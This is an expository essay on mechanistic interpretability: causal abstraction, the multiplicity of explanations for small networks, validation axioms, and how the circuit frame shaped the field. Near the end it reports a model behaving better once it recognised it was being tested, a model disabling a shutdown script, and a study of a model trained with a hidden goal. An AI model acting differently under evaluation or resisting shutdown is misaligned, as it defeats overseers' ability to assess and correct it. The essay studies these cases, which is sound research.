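An output above 0.5 counts as 1. Two algorithms give the right answer on all four inputs. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either is true. To find out which algorithm the network implements, we can run the network on a base input but replace h₁ with its value on a source input.

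| Base (A, B) | Source (A, B) | Network's answer | Prediction if h₁ is "A or B" | Prediction if h₁ is "A but not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With N possible inputs, there are N² pairs of base and source:

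IIA = (number of pairs with matching answers) / N²

The predictions for "A or B" match the network on all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 100%. The predictions for "A but not B" match on 10, so the IIA is 62.5%. The two algorithms give the same output on every ordinary input, so only the swaps can distinguish them.

In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers did not find the two comparisons in separate groups of neurons, but they did find them after rotating the layer's activations, which means describing the same activations with a different set of axes. The rotation is part of the mapping, so the result depends on which mappings researchers allow.

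### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Perfect IIA does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first searched for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when run on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they assigned logic gates to the neurons in every way that fitted the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms instead and searched for neurons that implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

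Many of the readings passed because the test was weak. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, one circuit had 24 readings. Two of these give the same labels to the last two hidden neurons, p and q, and differ only in the output gate, which is "not p" in one and "q but not p" in the other.

| Input or intervention | p | q | "not p" | "q but not p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
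| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, with p copied from 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No ordinary input makes both p and q equal to 0, so ordinary runs can't distinguish the two readings. Copying p from one run into another produces that combination, and the two readings then predict different answers. The search for readings did not use such interventions.

The search that did use them was much more selective. For the same network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas for XOR, and only four had mappings with perfect IIA. Two of those four are the same calculation with the labels reversed, so a neuron that stands for "not both" in one formula stands for "both" in the other.

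Even so, fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. XOR has only four inputs, but a larger network trained on a richer task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

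### Any algorithm in any network

The mappings in those experiments were simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when a mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
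- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The problem is similar to the one with Putnam's rock. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough mapping can contain a separate rule for each input. Each rule can specify the answer the algorithm would give and the activations that would make the network give the same answer. A perfect match between the algorithm and the network may then be due more to the mapping than to the network.

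Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They used the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, and an algorithm whose only inner variable records the order of the names. With a neural network as the mapping, the IIA reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, and it was also high on small trained models that had never learned the task.

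Rotations gave more plausible results. On the same task, their IIA was high only late in training and rose roughly in line with the model's performance. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may add something the model lacks. In the task with two pairs of objects, the comparisons seemed to become hard to find in the third layer with rotations, but could be found in every layer with the more powerful mapping. A claim about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the type of mapping.

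If researchers allow only linear mappings, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any mapping, even a perfect match is no evidence that the network implements the description. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks do sometimes store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position. But they knew of no non-linear variable shown to affect the behaviour of a pretrained large language model.

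### Restrictions on the mapping

Allowing only linear mappings rules out the trivial matches but leaves more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues used a stricter rule, allowing only mappings between logic gates and groups of neurons, with no rotation, and still found 159 such mappings.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not always narrow the candidates to one. In the XOR experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally minimal explanations. A symmetry of the model turns each into the other, so any preference that is unchanged by the symmetry has to rate them equally.

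Some of the remaining freedom in choosing a description is harmless. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) examines hidden variables that researchers can detect only through their effects. The values of these variables can always be relabelled without changing any observation of the visible variables or the result of any intervention on them. Under simple conditions, the only relabellings still possible are changes of scale and offset, or changes that keep the values in order.

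The ε-machine gives a unique description of a network's behaviour, but not of the mechanism that produces it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes the ε-machine as the smallest set of states that contains everything useful for predicting a process. Like the smallest automaton for a language, it puts two histories in the same state when they have the same possible futures. The network's own mechanism may be more complicated. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe, for example, had far more internal states than the two-state machine that matched its behaviour. Kolen and Pollack also criticised this approach because the smallest machine depends on how the observer measures the system. This dependence matters less for a language model's outputs, because its tokens are already a fixed set of symbols.

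### Predictions for new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the result of Sutter and colleagues but draw a different conclusion from it. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, however complicated, because someone can still use the mapping to control the network. But they argue that not every such claim explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations.

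Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who sees two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, this explanation was too general. They also cite work on language models, in which variables that researchers had located with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

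This standard rules out at least some trivial matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained the more powerful mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. However, their mappings did work on unseen sentences with familiar names. A test of generalisation is therefore informative only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

Generalisation can't always single out an explanation either, because it can distinguish only between explanations that predict different behaviour on testable inputs. XOR has only four inputs, apart from noisy versions of them, so most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found would remain.

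### Axioms for a valid interpretation

A stricter standard would check every step of an explanation, as well as the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an interpretation as a program with one step for each part of the network. The researcher also has to provide two translations: one from activations to the program's values, and another from the program's values back to activations. Four axioms then require small error rates on four tests:

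| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the program's values with the network's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Put the program's values into the network and compare the outputs | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Testing the steps together matters because small errors can accumulate. IIA compares only outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the network's internal values match the algorithm's.

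Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and up to five variables. The network seems to test combinations of true and false values in 34 neurons, and it outputs yes if any of these neurons is strongly active. Palumbo and colleagues compared two readings of the neurons. In the simple reading, each neuron has a list of combinations and is active if any of them makes the formula true. The detailed reading uses a decision tree, because some combinations make a neuron less active. The table gives upper confidence limits for the error rates.

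| Test | Simple reading | Detailed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction of which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Changed output when the prediction replaces the activations | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The detailed reading predicts the neurons better, while the simple one preserves the network's answers better. The axioms don't determine which matters more, so they don't settle which reading to use.

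The axioms also don't specify how closely two values have to match. Palumbo and colleagues tested the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition, and observed no errors. But for the middle step, they counted two values as equal if both led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for that step was 100%.

Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient. Like the compact proofs for group networks, the axioms measure how good an explanation is, and two different explanations can both do well. The axioms are most useful for finding the step where an explanation fails.

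### Usefulness, and comparison without a name

Researchers can also stop looking for a unique explanation and ask instead whether an explanation is useful. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state their goals. They point to a dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation. Critics argued that such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders replied that the interventions still let researchers predict and control the model. Both can be right, because an engineer may be able to change a model's answer without knowing how the model normally produces it, while an auditor needs that knowledge to judge whether the model will behave differently in deployment.

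Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation without requiring anyone to state it. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should still use the same algorithm. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no such difference, the score is close to 1. The score separated the sorting programs from the counting programs in their six hand-coded transformers.

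They also applied the method to the task of naming the indirect object. Scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The agreement is encouraging, but the method depended on those circuits to determine which parts were safe to alter.

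By this measure, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 160 million were equivalent on the task. If the method works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. But they would still have to explain the small model, and Sun and Toneva acknowledge that more than one explanation might fit it.

None of these replies guarantees a unique account of how a network works. Tests on new inputs probably narrow the options most, because they can rule out an explanation that fits everything observed so far.

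### Translation and conflict

Several explanations are a problem only if they disagree. Sometimes two descriptions translate into each other, so that every intervention on one corresponds to an intervention on the other with the same result. Labelling a neuron "both" or "not both" is a simple case, and so are the sign-flipping and two-element-group descriptions of a parity network. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results. No experiment can distinguish such descriptions, so people can use whichever is more convenient. The two languages of the bicycle wheel also cause no problem, because anyone who knows how the dot moves can work out both.

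A translation can still be awkward. For example, one intervention on the first of Geiger and colleagues' two circuits became two changes in the second. One might prefer the circuit that makes interventions simpler, but that is a preference about what makes a good explanation, which an experiment can't settle.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, two correct explanations can be incompatible. If one neuron passes its value unchanged to a neuron in the next layer, a researcher could find the same variable in either neuron. Their counts therefore overstate real conflict, though it is hard to tell by how much.

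Two descriptions conflict when they predict different results for the same intervention, as "not p" and "q but not p" do. An intervention can also distinguish a two-state machine from a counter. Suppose a recurrent network computes parity by counting the 1s, but its count is reliable only up to 60. We let it read two 1s, then replace its state with the state it has after reading 58. Both totals are even, so the two-state description predicts that nothing will change. If the network is a counter, it may start making mistakes after three more 1s, when its count passes 60.

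A researcher with two conflicting descriptions can look for an intervention like this and carry it out. The result can rule out one of them, but it doesn't rule out every alternative to the other. Interpreting the result also requires assumptions about the intervention. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state such assumptions. One it lists for activation patching is that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits. If the swap from 2 to 58 activated such a circuit, the mistakes that followed might come from a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

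## Has the choice of frame steered the field's findings?

An experiment can compare only descriptions that someone has proposed. If most researchers look for circuits, most of the explanations that pass their tests will be circuits, even if other descriptions would have passed equally well. Whether this has happened is partly a historical question, because researchers described neural networks as automata and dynamical systems long before they described them as circuits.

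### Before the circuit vocabulary

Barez and colleagues begin their history of interpretability in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular networks could represent. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman gave an early dynamical description of a small recurrent network by analysing how its hidden state moved as it read a sentence word by word. At about the same time, other researchers were extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks. Both approaches suited recurrent networks, whose state changes with every symbol.

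Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a later natural language processing community that began publishing analyses of language models' internals around 2016. Its members used probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, and some drew on linguistics and automata theory. As an example of the interest in automata, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Weiss and colleagues, who extracted automata from recurrent networks and later designed RASP.

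### How circuits became the standard vocabulary

The circuit vocabulary came from computer vision. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their explicit comparisons were with biology, even though the word "circuit" suggests electronics and they found neurons that compute AND, OR and XOR of visual features. They likened their work to the discovery of cells under the microscope, and took the term "circuit motif", for a pattern that recurs in many circuits, from systems biology.

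One of their circuits detects dog heads, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either direction. Olah and colleagues had expected something messier, since the network could have detected heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using the algorithm they had found in the network, and it behaved much like the original. These results gave researchers good reasons to adopt the vocabulary.

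Olah and colleagues presented their claims both as facts about networks and as advice on how to understand them. An experiment can show that a claim about a particular circuit is wrong, but it is much harder to show that looking for circuits is a poor way to understand networks.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. The same research programme turned to language models in 2021, without engaging much with the community that already studied them. Its first explicit definition of the field compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers therefore had the idea of recovering a program early on, but in practice they mostly recovered graphs of components. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that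 mechanistic interpretability still built strongly on circuits, with automata theory a niche but growing topic.

The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has chapters on circuits and on feature extraction, but none on programs, automata, dynamical systems or algebra. Its chapter on learning dynamics covers how networks change during training, and its historical introduction presents automata as a forerunner of circuit discovery. The survey is limited evidence about the whole field because it concentrates on transformers and AI safety.

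### A similar split in neuroscience

Neuroscientists disagree about the brain in a similar way. Suppose a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and has to judge which way most of them are going. In one kind of explanation, neurons that respond to motion send signals to other neurons, which add up the evidence until there is enough for a decision. Neuroscientists call this view Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes. In the other kind, the activity of a whole population of neurons moves through a space with one axis for the motion and another for the choice. They call this view Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield, who modelled memories as attractors.

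Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, explicitly adopted the Hopfieldian view and identified mechanistic interpretability with the Sherringtonian one. They give a model prompts that vary in some concept, such as honesty, record its activations and fit a direction that tracks the concept, rather than tracing connections. They can then use the direction to monitor the model, or shift its activations either way along it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, they improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over asking the model directly.

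Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits probably can't fully explain neural networks, even in principle. Their evidence is that networks with a residual stream refine their answers gradually and often keep working when someone removes a layer. This is a weak argument against circuits, because each layer only adds to a running sum. Removing one leaves many other paths through the network, and a graph can represent those paths. For example, the GPT-2 circuit for naming the indirect object had backup heads that took over when researchers disabled others.

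The two approaches are also closer in practice than in theory. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) notes that activation patching, a standard tool for finding circuits, can count as a very fine-grained form of representation engineering. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats different tools as ways to answer questions at different levels of analysis. Neuroscientists have looked for common ground too. In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) brought supporters of both views together at a conference.

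Researchers who replace circuits with another frame still risk letting it steer their findings. Fernando and Guitchounts argue that circuit research repeats a mistake from early neuroscience, the search for "grandmother cells" that each respond to one specific person or thing. They used dynamical systems instead, but the periodic orbits they reported may reflect that frame more than the network.

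### Tasks and measures that suit the frame

The best evidence for steering is the match between each frame, the tasks its users study and the way they measure success.

| Frame | Typical task | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | choose between two possible next tokens | the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything else |
| Program | sort a list or recognise a formal language | a short program makes the same predictions as the network |
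| Finite-state machine | recognise strings or predict the output of a hidden Markov model | the machine's states or beliefs match the network's |
| Dynamical system | remember a direction or add up sentiment | fixed points predict how the state moves |
| Algebra | combine two elements of a group | group representations explain the weights and outputs |

A researcher who studies group multiplication is likely to find group structure, because any correct network's answers must respect that structure. Similarly, in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained discrete transformers and tested them on a set of tasks from the paper that introduced RASP. The method found programs with more than 99% accuracy on five of the seven tasks. Even with this favourable choice of tasks, ordinary transformers did better on most of them, and in the hardest setting the gap was more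 than 50 percentage points.

Researchers sometimes use one frame to supply the right answers for testing methods from another. Sun and Toneva describe a collection of 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote and another of 86 RASP programs with their compiled transformers. A circuit-finding method could do well on compiled transformers only because they are tidy, so some researchers convert them into versions whose weights look more like those of trained transformers.

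Barez and colleagues note that different measures of success make it hard to compare progress across methods. Researchers compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, and circuits by how faithful and complete they are. A method can therefore improve for years by its own measure without anyone learning whether its frame suits the network.

Direct comparisons seem to be rare. For example, no one has yet directly compared the rival accounts of addition in language models. In the dispute over group multiplication, a third team did make such a comparison and found structure that both earlier teams had missed.

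Researchers also have direct evidence that a method can impose its frame on a network. Adriaensen and Maene extracted two-state parity machines from transformers that failed on long strings, where a two-state parity machine would succeed. Sparse autoencoders produced a hierarchy among artificial concepts that had none. In both cases, researchers detected the error because they could compare the description with a known answer or with the network's behaviour. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in work on language models, where the right answer is usually unknown.

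### Other reasons for the same choices

Network architecture can explain much of this history. InceptionV1 processes each image in a single pass without loops, so a wiring diagram describes it naturally. A transformer also runs through its layers once for each token. In both cases, the weights change from layer to layer, while fixed points and transition tables are most useful when the same rule applies repeatedly. When researchers began building looped transformers, they again studied fixed points and stability, as one would expect if architecture guides the choice of frame.

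But architecture can't be the whole explanation. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP for transformers in 2021, the same year circuit researchers turned to language models, yet three years later this kind of work was still niche within mechanistic interpretability. The circuit researchers had brought their vocabulary from work on vision models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe social reasons why it spread. The new community had its own forums, training programmes and funding, and results from Anthropic often shaped what it studied.

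Researchers also choose problems they can solve. Olah and colleagues wrote that making reliably true statements about a whole network is very difficult, but that anyone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They acknowledged that statements about small circuits cover far less than the model's overall behaviour. Group multiplication in small networks is also attractive because it is tractable. Choosing tractable cases is sensible, but if researchers study only behaviours with small circuits, their results will make small circuits look more common than they are.

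A frame doesn't stop researchers from noticing things they did not expect. Olah and colleagues found neurons they had not anticipated, which respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other. These neurons help the network locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. They also found that curve detectors come in families that cover all 360 degrees, with weights that rotate to match each detector's orientation. So in 2020, researchers who described features as directions had already recorded a circular pattern. More recently, Bhalla and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found an unexpected curve for scientific uncertainty.

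These findings suggest that researchers can still find things that don't fit the frame, though the frame may have delayed some discoveries. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a researcher who complained in 2024 that the mechanistic interpretability community was only then rediscovering curved structures that others had already described.

### Induction heads as a circuit and as a program

Induction heads are the clearest example of a mechanism that researchers found with one frame and then found again with another. They help a language model continue a repeated pattern, such as ABABA, by finding what followed A earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 and 2022 as a circuit of two connected heads.

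Zhou and colleagues brought the mechanism into the program frame in 2023, when they designed RASP-L and included in its library a function called "induct", modelled on induction heads. In 2026, Huang and colleagues decompiled a small transformer that copies lists that have no repeated items and obtained the same procedure.

This agreement is good evidence that the mechanism is not just a product of the circuit vocabulary, but the two findings were not fully independent. Huang and colleagues knew about induction heads, took their pruning method from circuit discovery and studied a task for which the mechanism is an obvious solution. Still, their translation started from every path through the trained network, so it could have produced a different program.

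Neither description is complete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads explain only part of the behaviour, because a full account would also explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved token into a prediction. Rewriting the two heads as code doesn't fill that gap.

### Judging methods by usefulness

Some researchers have responded to these problems by caring less about the frame and more about whether a method helps with a practical task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) announced that the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. He was also the first author of the 2023 study that explained modular addition by rotation. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably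 dead".

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the most direct testimony that measuring success within a frame can mislead researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team spent much of 2024 on these tools and improved their accuracy in reconstructing activations at a given level of sparsity. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tools to be useful, so in the first six months the team learned little about whether they could provide an interpretable description of any activation.

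The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few sparse features would work better than others on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers discover things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team concluded that the autoencoders were useful, but not enough to justify the work the field was putting into them.

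A method can be useful without providing a complete explanation, as a case from Anthropic shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of the company's alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to find a circuit or program that explained how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler method.

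In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not need to analyze the model's activations. In its post, the team recommends trying such simple methods first and admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards "fancy" techniques.

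Judging methods by practical tests makes it harder for a frame to succeed only by its own standard, but it also favors some models over others as research subjects. The team does not consider toy models, or small language models such as GPT-2 small, good starting points for open-ended research, because their quirks may not carry over to leading models. Yet researchers have been able to compare frames in most detail on small networks. Practical tests also can't distinguish between two descriptions that lead to the same successful intervention.

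Other researchers still want a complete account. Barez and colleagues describe an "ambitious" programme that Gao, first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, set out in 2025. Gao argues for starting with loose measures of progress and gradually making them stricter. Gao's examples are the quality of features and the faithfulness of circuits, so the programme would still measure progress in terms of one frame. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that focusing on impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific advances. The team agreed that such curiosity should guide part of the field.

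### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by model of computation. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, but that category is not defined by frame. The claims that circuits dominate and that researchers rarely compare frames are therefore impressions, though people with different views of the field share the first.

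A useful survey of papers would record each one's task, frame and measure of success, and whether it tested a rival description. It could show how closely tasks and frames go together, but not which the researchers chose first. An experiment could give better evidence of the frame's influence. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams to find out what it was. The teams used different techniques, so their techniques could be compared. A similar study could give each team the same network but a different model of computation, then test every team's predictions on the same new inputs and interventions.
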